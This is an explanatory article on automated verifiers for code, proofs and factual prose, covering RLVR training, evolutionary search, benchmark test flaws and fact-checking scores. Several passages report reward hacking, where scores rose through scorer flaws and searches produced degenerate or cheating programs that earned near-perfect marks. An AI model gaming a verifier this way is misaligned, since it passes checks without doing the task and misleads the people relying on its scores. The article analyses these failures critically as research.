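# Automated verifiers for domains where correctness cannot be executed: fact-checking, confidence scores and reasoning checks

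## What an automated verifier does in mathematics and code

An automated verifier is a program that takes a task and a proposed answer and returns a score or a verdict without human involvement. Language models, which generate text and computer code, can improve by producing many attempts at a task while a verifier selects which ones to keep or reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often determine whether an attempt is right by running it. Factual prose, advice and informal argument can't be checked by running them, so researchers have built substitutes, mainly fact-checkers that attach a degree of confidence to each verdict and methods that translate reasoning into something a machine can execute.

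A verifier can be written as a function V(x, y) that returns a score for answer y to task x. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The verifier can run the submitted function on the list [3, 1, 2] and compare the output with [1, 2, 3], then try an empty list, a list with repeated numbers and one already in order. Programmers call each comparison a unit test and the collection a test suite. V might return 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it might return the share of tests that pass. V does not read the code, so a slow sorting method and a fast one earn the same score unless somebody adds a test for speed.

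Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, gives a stricter example. The author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. Problems with short answers allow a simpler design. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes answer checkers that extract the final answer from a longer solution, normalise its format and compare it with an answer key. Each of these designs relies on executable ground truth, a standard of correctness that a program can apply by running something.

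Such verifiers are inexpensive to run, which matters when a system must score thousands of attempts. They normally give the same answer the same verdict each time, so a change in the score reflects a change in the answers. The verdict also does not depend on how well the author writes. Lean rejects a proof with a gap however persuasive the commentary around it, whereas a human marker might accept the gap if the author confidently writes "clearly".

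### Selecting, searching and training

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a task, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If each answer has an independent chance p of being right and the verifier makes no mistakes, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 50, that is about 92%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model tends to repeat its own errors, but the formula shows why a verifier can help so much even when the model is rarely right. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of problems whose solutions are hard to discover but can be checked by deterministic programs.

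Best-of-n throws the near misses away. Evolutionary search keeps them and builds on them. A well-known example is AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that maps any candidate to one or more numbers, where higher is better. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration.
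2. It puts these, with their scores, into a prompt, and a language model proposes an edit to the parent. The edit plays the part of a mutation.
3. It applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the resulting child.
4. It stores the child with its score, and promising children become parents in later rounds.

In this role the verifier is a fitness function, and its score decides which candidates survive. For many mathematical problems the function is very short. If the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, for example, the function runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property and returns the graph's size.

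Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied the system to 67 problems and mostly evolved search procedures instead of the mathematical objects themselves. Each candidate program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score was that of the best object it found. A single compute-intensive call to a language model could then lead to millions of checks, which is practical only when each check takes almost no compute.

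Novikov and colleagues report a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best known method of its type had needed 49. Their evaluator rounded every entry of a proposed solution to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring it, to rule out solutions that were only approximately correct. On more than 50 mathematical problems, their system matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

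Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it handles only problems for which somebody can devise an automated evaluator, and they put tasks that need manual experiments out of scope. The system does accept grades from a language model for qualities that are hard to program, such as the simplicity of a solution, but they had not optimised it for that setting. Georgiev and colleagues add that the search works best when the score is smooth enough to climb in small steps, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician has to design scoring code that reflects the intended mathematics. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, warns that the search may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores.

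Training is the use that changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. Training adjusts the policy so that its expected reward rises. Earlier practice took the reward from a second model, which developers had fitted to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) put a verification function in that model's place and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training then maximises the average of

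v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where v is the verifier's score, π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart. The constant β sets the cost of that drift.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, it needs no separate model to estimate how good an answer ought to be, because the group of answers supplies the baseline. The policy writes G answers to the same prompt, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an advantage

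Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Take eight answers, two of them right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

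If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) presents a set of 1,087 programming tasks, of which a model never solved 138 and always solved 379. Only on the other 570, just over half, is a group of that model's answers likely to contain both successes and failures.

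The formula uses only the reward, not whether the answer is true. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which did much to popularise the method, used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks for a related reason. It reports reward hacking with learned reward models, meaning that the score rose because of flaws in the scorer rather than better answers.

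### Errors in executable checkers

A verifier that accepts or rejects can be wrong in two ways.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | true positive | false positive |
| **Verifier rejects** | false negative | true negative |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The two errors have different effects on what a policy learns, so a single accuracy figure that combines them leaves out important information. Rule-based checkers and test suites make both errors fairly often.

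Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such errors by rewriting correct answers in ways that preserve the mathematical meaning by construction, so any rejection is a proven false negative. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Hard mathematics seldom caused the failures. For one checker, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of them, and adding a full stop to a correct expression could be enough to get it rejected. One of the four also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer it judged from 10,000 upwards.

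Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so Xin's percentages are not error rates in ordinary use. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives a better estimate of those rates. In its mathematical datasets, rule-based checkers marked an average of 14% of correct responses wrong.

Test suites often accept incorrect code because a finite number of tests cannot cover every input. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming issues on which a model must write a patch that passes the project's tests. For one issue, the patch had to convert a database password to text before giving it to another program. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that omitted the conversion, passed this test and failed when the password was a number. Strengthened tests across the benchmark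 rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%, and the leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

That figure is somewhat uncertain because language models wrote the new tests, and a new test can be too strict. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen tests that reject valid alternative solutions. Still, Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a simpler coding benchmark that inspected programs that had passed the old tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only about half were wrong.

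The successor benchmark has problems too. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a move to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. In July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that advice and estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict and required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, which produces false negatives. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passed. The remaining faults were prompts that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong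 behaviour.

The estimate may well be low, because nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, that score must include passes on defective tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory of the original code may explain the rest.

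Proof checking is the most secure of these methods, but its guarantee is narrow. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that Lean's kernel certifies a proof of the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that looks the same as the textbook's can mean something else. One problem in their audit had contradictory hypotheses, which imply any conclusion, so the proof was trivial. Their tools flagged 4,833 possible defects across five benchmarks and their variants. Most of these are warnings that a person still needs to review, but 398 came with a mechanical proof of the fault.

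These verifiers make mistakes, as a checker of factual prose does. The difference is one of degree, and it lies partly in how people find the mistakes. Xin established a false negative without a judge, and anyone who doubts the password example can run it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* does this kind of checking systematically. Language models from two families look for faulty patches among those that passed, a concrete counterexample confirms the fault, and the counterexample becomes a new test. The procedure yielded 493 new tests on 143 tasks, and the reference solution passes all of them. Some judgement is still needed, because running a patch shows what it does with a given input, but not whether the person who wrote the issue wanted something else. When two authors examined 15 of the alleged false positives without knowing the verdicts, one considered 10 of the patches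 incorrect and the other 12.

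## What is missing when the ground truth cannot be executed

Ground truth is executable only if a program can apply the standard and people agree that the result settles whether the answer is right. For factual prose, a program can often do part of the work, such as querying a database, so the second requirement is usually the harder one to meet. Five examples, ordered from easiest to hardest, show the main obstacles.

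Numerical answers are easy to check. A program can multiply 17 by 24 and compare the result with the submission. For a competition problem, it usually compares the submission with a stored answer. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes tasks that include a way to check them, such as a coding task with test cases, from tasks that a program can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. The comparison is quick in both cases, but someone has to solve the problem before there can be an answer key, and any mistake in the key is repeated every time the problem is used.

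Looking up a date in a database tests whether an answer agrees with a record, which is only evidence about the event and may be incomplete. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, was signed on 25 March 1957 and took effect on 1 January 1958. If the database holds only the date of signature, a program checking when the treaty took effect will reject the correct date. If the treaty is absent, the lookup can't show whether the answer is correct.

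A true claim is therefore different from a supported one: it is true if it matches the facts, and supported if the evidence the checker found backs it up. A true claim about a small village may have no support because nobody has written about the village, while a popular myth may have plenty. *Debating Truth* (2025), which has several language models debate a claim, offers four verdicts that all describe the evidence: "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking". A verifier that must return a single number also has to assign a value to "Not Enough Evidence". If it gives such claims zero, it treats obscure truths the same as inventions. If it ignores them, a writer can avoid penalties by making claims that nobody can check.

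The claim that most states say the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy is vaguely worded. "Most" could mean at least 97 of the 193 member states, or a majority of those that have addressed the subject. "Say" could cover a speech, a vote or a joint letter. It is also unclear whether "lacks legitimacy" describes the view of a government that calls the Council unrepresentative and wants seats added, but still accepts its resolutions as binding. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, includes a label for claims that are too vague to judge, with "Ohio is the best state" as its example.

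The claim about the Council is easier to check than the one about Ohio, because someone could settle the definitions and count, but the evidence would still be incomplete. *The UN Security Council debates 1992-2023*, a collection of speeches first released in 2019, covers only one forum, and a state that never spoke there may have expressed its view elsewhere. Different reasonable definitions may also give different verdicts, so a checker that answers "supported" should state which interpretation it used.

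Medical advice adds disagreement among experts, which later sections quantify, and the problem of omission. A reply about chest pain could contain only true statements and still fail to tell the reader to call an ambulance. A verifier that checks the statements in the reply can't detect this omission unless someone supplies a list of what a good answer should contain, and no such list exists for most questions.

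There may be no written criteria for judging an essay. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it. A perfect check of correctness would not supply the missing criteria. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) has a theorem on this for mathematics ("Verification is not taste"), set in an idealised model where a generator can check whether any statement is correct with a perfect checker. The checker's answers help the generator eventually cover the valuable mathematics only by identifying which body of correct statements the generator is working in.

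These obstacles need different remedies. Retrieving more documents helps when evidence is incomplete, but it does nothing for criteria that nobody has written down.

### The argument for extending search

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that language models have verified them. His example has four items: the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is novel and the writing is readable. Mathematicians and programmers already work this way with Lean and unit tests, and he expects other knowledge work to follow as models get better at verifying. The argument for letting such checks guide a search has three premises:

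1. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it.
2. A check that makes mistakes can still rank answers better than chance.
3. A search needs only a ranking, so it can make progress without a perfect verifier.

Jason Wei's 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. People can also make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and the scores can rank solutions by degree. Factual prose often fails to meet several of these conditions.

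Davidson and colleagues compared how well models produce facts with how well they recognise them. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it a score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it is shown one right and one wrong score for the same game, and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. They also trained eight open models on invented facts. Across these models, the ability to recognise a fact appeared before the ability to produce it, and it held up better during later training on other material.

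The advantage disappears for facts that few texts mention, because the model can neither produce nor recognise them. The models did not reliably do both for the winning lottery numbers of any year from 2002 to 2024. Facts that change cause a different failure. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models began to produce it but still accepted the old one. Commercial models showed a milder version of this failure with the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was another song from the top ten. These tests relied on the models' memory, so a checker that retrieves documents could avoid some of the errors.

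Retrieval takes time, however, and Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Similarly, he says anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. People have long disagreed about how far the asymmetry extends. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of its author's differences with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to whether verifying solutions is generally easy.

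The premise about ranking has a mathematical basis. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate what a noisy verifier is worth in best-of-n sampling. Let G be the true quality of an answer and P the verifier's score, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is noise that is independent of P. Picking the answer with the highest P does not favour high or low values of Z, so the noise averages out to zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

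E[G] = ρ · E[max P] ≈ ρ√(2 ln n)

where the approximation holds for large n. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 therefore gets half the improvement that a perfect one would get from the same candidates. More candidates can make up the difference, but a great many more. For large n the noisy verifier needs about n^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier with n. For ρ = 0.5 and n = 16 this formula gives 65,536. It overstates the requirement by up to 24 times at such small budgets, which still leaves thousands.

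In this model, a noisy verifier never makes selection harmful as long as ρ is positive. Real verifiers can make it harmful because their errors are not independent of the features that raise the score. Reddy and Karmakar show this in a small test of finding a short program that reproduces eight input–output pairs. One verifier runs each program, and the other is a simple statistical model that predicts the score from how often each instruction appears. With a single candidate, the average true score is 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, selection by execution reaches 0.831, while selection by the statistical model reaches only 0.104, down from a peak at around 512 candidates. In a larger set of programs, quality levels off instead of falling, so the decline is not inevitable.

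Even a correct ranking may do little to help an evolutionary search if partial successes don't lead towards a full success. The less successful of two experiments with language-model judges had a problem of this kind.

### Two experiments with language-model judges

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fitness function of an evolutionary search with a language model. The system, MADE, first splits the user's request into small requirements. For a chart, it checks whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title, rather than whether it is good. In each round, a small model writes or revises solutions, and a stronger model marks every requirement as met or unmet and explains what is wrong. The fitness score is the share of requirements met. The search kept four solutions at a time and ran for three rounds.

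The main result comes from DevAI, a benchmark of 55 software projects with 365 requirements. MADE met 61.9% of the requirements once prerequisites were taken into account, against 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best of three earlier systems. The best of MADE's initial solutions already met 48.5% before any evolution, so the search added 13.4 percentage points. During the search, the number of projects that met every requirement fell from two (3.64%) to one (1.82%).

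The baseline is also uncertain. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which introduced DevAI, used both an automated judge and a panel of three people to assess the earlier systems. The 39.9% for GPT-Pilot matches the automated judge's figure, while the panel's figure was 28.96%. Using the panel's figure would widen MADE's lead, but no such panel assessed MADE's output, so its score may also be too high by an unknown amount.

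On two of the four benchmarks, BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge that guided the search also produced the reported scores. The average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on BigGen, which tests reasoning and other abilities, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on MatPlotBench, which tests chart drawing. The search kept solutions because this judge scored them highly, so its scores would be expected to rise whether or not the solutions improved. The MatPlotBench scores are somewhat better grounded, since the judge compares each chart with a reference image. For DevAI and for InfoBench, where the share of difficult instructions followed in full rose from 72% to 95%, Zhao and colleagues name no separate scorer, so those gains are not clearly independent evidence either.

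Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by raising the randomness of its output and having it mark the same charts repeatedly. Agreement between the marks was high, at 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge is therefore consistent enough to guide a search, but a judge with a fixed bias would also pass this test. Comparing the judge with people is a better test, and it is possible even for subjective qualities. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) evolved simulated creatures to suit words such as "adorably" and "weirdly", using a model that interprets images to judge them. For some of the words, it also ran an evolution in which people selected the creatures, and compared the outcomes.

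Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, had much less success with a language-model judge. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to look for bijections between sets of mathematical objects such as paths on a grid. A bijection is a rule that pairs the members of two sets one to one. For part of the score, the evaluator ran each program on all the objects of a small size and measured how many targets it reached, how many of its outputs were distinct and how many belonged to the right set. A language model supplied the rest by looking for cheating, checking that the code matched its description and rating the program for simplicity and insight.

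The system found one of the two known bijections but failed on the other, which GPT-5 could produce when prompted directly. It also failed on an open problem. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the executable score. A map either is a bijection or isn't, and the correct rule may depend on a single idea that fixes several faults at once. In the failed search for the known bijection, the best program reached 13 of 14 targets, up from 8, without finding the general rule. Even in the successful search, 73 programs contained 26 different maps but had only 10 different scores for the share of targets reached, so different maps often had the same score.

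The language model's scores were also a problem, because repeated evaluations of the same program by the same model covered the whole range of possible scores. No weight for the judge's scores worked well, since a low weight didn't penalise useless solutions enough and a high weight let lucky scores misdirect the search. Some useless solutions listed every object in both sets and paired them by position, which is a valid pairing but explains nothing. Explicit instructions stopped this, but on the open problem the system then wrote a program that searched for a suitable partner for each path, and that program received a near-perfect score. Brown and colleagues recommend using language models as filters, for instance to remove cheating programs, and not as scorers.

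The judges were asked different questions, which probably explains much of the contrast. MADE asked for yes-or-no verdicts on specific requirements, many of them visible in the output, whereas the bijection study asked for a number between 0 and 1 on qualities such as whether a program was intuitive. Access to evidence also matters. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a judge that could only answer questions about a project agreed with the human consensus on 65% of requirements for one system. Agreement rose to 90% when the judge also had tools to map the project, read its files and locate the relevant ones. Such comparisons are somewhat limited, because pairs of human evaluators disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the same requirements before they discussed them.

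Failures were also easier to notice in the bijection study than in MADE. The bijection researchers had an executable test and enough expertise to recognise a worthless solution with a high score. MADE's reported results rest largely on automated marks, so a similar failure could have gone unnoticed. MADE shows that a search can produce work that satisfies a checklist in a language model's judgement, but it is uncertain whether the work improved as much as its marks.

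### A limit on automatic gates

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no verifier, however well designed, can be both sound and complete for all possible programs. The verifier in this proof is a gate, a program that looks at a system p and a proposed replacement q, always finishes, and accepts or rejects the change. The change is an improvement if J(q) > J(p), where J is the true score. A sound gate never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and a complete gate never rejects one that is.

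The proof constructs a candidate whose score contradicts the gate's decision. Let a program's true score be 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a program that, on input 0, runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem allows q to refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

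The same construction rules out even a searcher that only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Let every proposal be a copy of p except for one, which outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't. The searcher then either picks that proposal and makes it worthless, or misses the only improvement. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help either. If it errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program can simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would give the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists.

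Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their result concerns the worst case, so much may still be possible in restricted domains, and it does not cover gates that consult a person. A gate can also have one guarantee without the other, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful gate, which accepts a change only with a formal proof of improvement, is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements.

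Both guarantees return if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the list of proposals is finite, because the gate can then try everything. The troublesome candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would exceed the time limit. But the guarantees apply only to the time-limited score. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, and each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program solves correctly at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

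For factual prose, the impossibility result matters less than this example. The proof needs a candidate whose quality depends on the verdict, but the date on which the Treaty of Rome took effect doesn't change when a checker accepts it. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a reliable verifier exists for dates, statements about governments or medical replies. The positive result doesn't apply either, because it needs a score that a program can compute exactly. A fact-checker with a fixed limit on searching does resemble the time-limited gate. If a system improves by satisfying such a checker, claims whose evidence is easy to find may gradually displace true claims whose evidence takes longer to find.

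## How an automated fact-checker turns a text into a score

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The paper's method, also called FActScore, splits a text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then reports the text's factual precision, the share of those claims that a chosen source supports. Many later fact-checkers use the same approach.

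### The steps from text to verdict

Suppose an answer about an invented Marsh Bridge contains the sentence "Anna Holt, who trained in Vienna, designed it, and it is still the most elegant crossing in the region." A typical fact-checker works through six steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims. This sentence gives three: Anna Holt trained in Vienna, Anna Holt designed it, and it is the most elegant crossing in the region.
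2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Anna Holt designed it" becomes "Anna Holt designed the Marsh Bridge".
3. The checker drops claims that no evidence could settle, such as the one about elegance.
4. It searches a fixed collection of documents, or the web, for passages that bear on each remaining claim.
5. A second model, the judge, reads the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open. Some systems also attach a confidence to this verdict, which the next section explains.
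6. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

An error in extracting a claim can affect every later step. If a text says that the bridge "probably" opened in 1931 and the extracted claim omits "probably", the judge assesses a stronger claim than the original. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for answers to political and news questions, guards against this by extracting too many claims and then filtering them. It keeps only claims that stand alone, are specific enough to check, make a single assertion and preserve the meaning of the original response.

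The search can fail even on a simple claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it may take three passages, one for each of these facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the last passage shares with the claim is "France", so a search for the claim's words may miss it. Many systems therefore combine keyword search with a search that compares numerical representations of meaning. Others use a model to generate follow-up queries, such as "Which country is Alder in?"

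### How missing evidence changes the score

Suppose the full answer about the bridge contains ten claims. One is uncheckable, the evidence supports six and contradicts one, and the search finds nothing useful about the other two. The program drops the uncheckable claim, and the score for the remaining nine depends on how it treats the two that lack evidence.

| Claims without evidence | Calculation | Factual precision |
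|---|---|---|
| count against the text | 6/9 | 67% |
| are set aside | 6/7 | 86% |
| count in its favour | 8/9 | 89% |

FActScore uses the strictest rule. Its human annotators labeled each relevant claim as supported or not supported, and a claim that Wikipedia didn't mention counted as not supported. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search engine Perplexity. In 43% of cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another 23%, the annotators had read the whole page, often without finding any mention of the claim. One such claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her, which is fairly good evidence against a notable role. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence against another claim in the sample, that an actor had given money to charity.

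Wilde and colleagues used the most lenient rule, telling their raters to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it and true otherwise. Applied literally, this rule gives the bridge text a score of 8/9.

The choice also affects whether a writer can raise the score by padding. If the writer adds ten obscure claims that no search can confirm or contradict, the strict score falls from 67% to 32%, the score that excludes such claims stays at 86%, and the lenient score rises to 95%. Only the strict rule discourages padding, but it also penalizes obscure true claims, as described in the previous section.

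A program can also either average over a text's claims or fail any text that contains a false one, and the choice can change which model scores better. In Wilde and colleagues' comparison of four models, 4.30% of the claims in an average response from Claude Opus 4.7 were false, against 3.62% for Grok 4.3. But 41.1% of Claude's responses contained at least one false claim, slightly less than Grok's 42.9%. Grok made more claims per response, 19 against 17, which gave it more chances to get one wrong.

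### From FActScore to current systems

For a text y with a list of atomic claims A, and a knowledge source C, FActScore is

f(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[C supports a]

where the sum runs over every claim a in the list and the bracket equals 1 if C supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average over the prompts that it answers. The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether C supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

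People checked the first set of biographies by hand. ChatGPT scored 58%, the older InstructGPT scored 42%, and Perplexity scored only 71% even with a search engine. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, because each one contained 26 to 41 claims on average. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false.

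FActScore has no penalty for saying little. A model can raise its score by declining difficult questions, or by writing one safe sentence. Two successors in 2024 changed this and other parts of the method. SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check text on many more subjects. It also rewrites each claim to stand alone and lets a language model run several searches before it gives a verdict. The same paper added a measure called F1@K, which combines precision with a simple form of recall. The user chooses a number K of supported facts that a good answer should contain, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is then

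2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 10, the bridge text has a precision of 6/9, a recall of 6/10 and a score of 0.63. An answer consisting of one supported claim has perfect precision but a score of only 0.18.

VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer, extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and it reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that the claims make sense on their own. The earlier FActScore tries to break up everything in a text, which works for biographies but less well for answers that contain advice, opinions or hypothetical examples.

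Wilde and colleagues say they modeled their method on all three. Their judge is an agent built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that can search the web. It receives the claim, the user's question, the whole response and the response's date. The date matters for news, since a statement about who holds an office can be correct when a model writes it and wrong a month later.

### What an error of under 2% measures

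Min and colleagues report that their automatic version has an error rate of less than 2%. This rate is the difference between a model's automatic score and its score from human annotators. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so the automatic version can misjudge more than 2% of claims and still have an error rate this low.

Take 100 claims of which 60 are supported. If the checker wrongly rejects 15 of those and wrongly accepts 15 of the other 40, it reports a precision of 60%. The aggregate error is zero, although 30 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. In general, let p be the true precision, and let f and n be the checker's false positive and false negative rates on single claims. Then

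reported precision − true precision = (1 − p)f − pn

which is zero whenever the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equal in number.

In Min and colleagues' comparison, random verdicts would give every model a score of 50%, only 8.3 points from ChatGPT's true score. As a judge, ChatGPT was more accurate on individual claims than a judge based on the smaller LLaMA model, but the LLaMA judge came closer to the human score for two of the three models tested. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly wrong acceptances, which added up to inflate the score, while LLaMA's were more evenly split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, which partly cancelled out.

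No single version of the checker had an error below 2% on all three models. The LLaMA version that was within 0.4 points for ChatGPT underestimated Perplexity's score by 9.9 points, while a version that was almost exact for Perplexity overestimated ChatGPT's by 17 points. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the balance between the two kinds of mistake changes with p, so a checker that happens to be accurate for one model can be biased for a better one.

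An average over many biographies is still useful for comparing models. Two versions of the checker ranked 12 models and a set of human-written biographies in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores. But errors cancel out much less when a system needs a verdict on one claim or a score for one answer, so f and n are the important numbers for those uses.

### How often the verdicts are right

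Researchers usually measure a checker's verdicts against those of human experts, who disagree with each other more than one might expect. In NewsBench, specialists with fact-checking experience judged the same claims independently. Their agreement on the test set was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.83 when experts classified the type of source a response cited, such as scholarly or journalistic.

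Wilde and colleagues asked the experts for their reasoning and concluded that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. One of their examples is the claim about the UN Security Council's legitimacy from the previous section.

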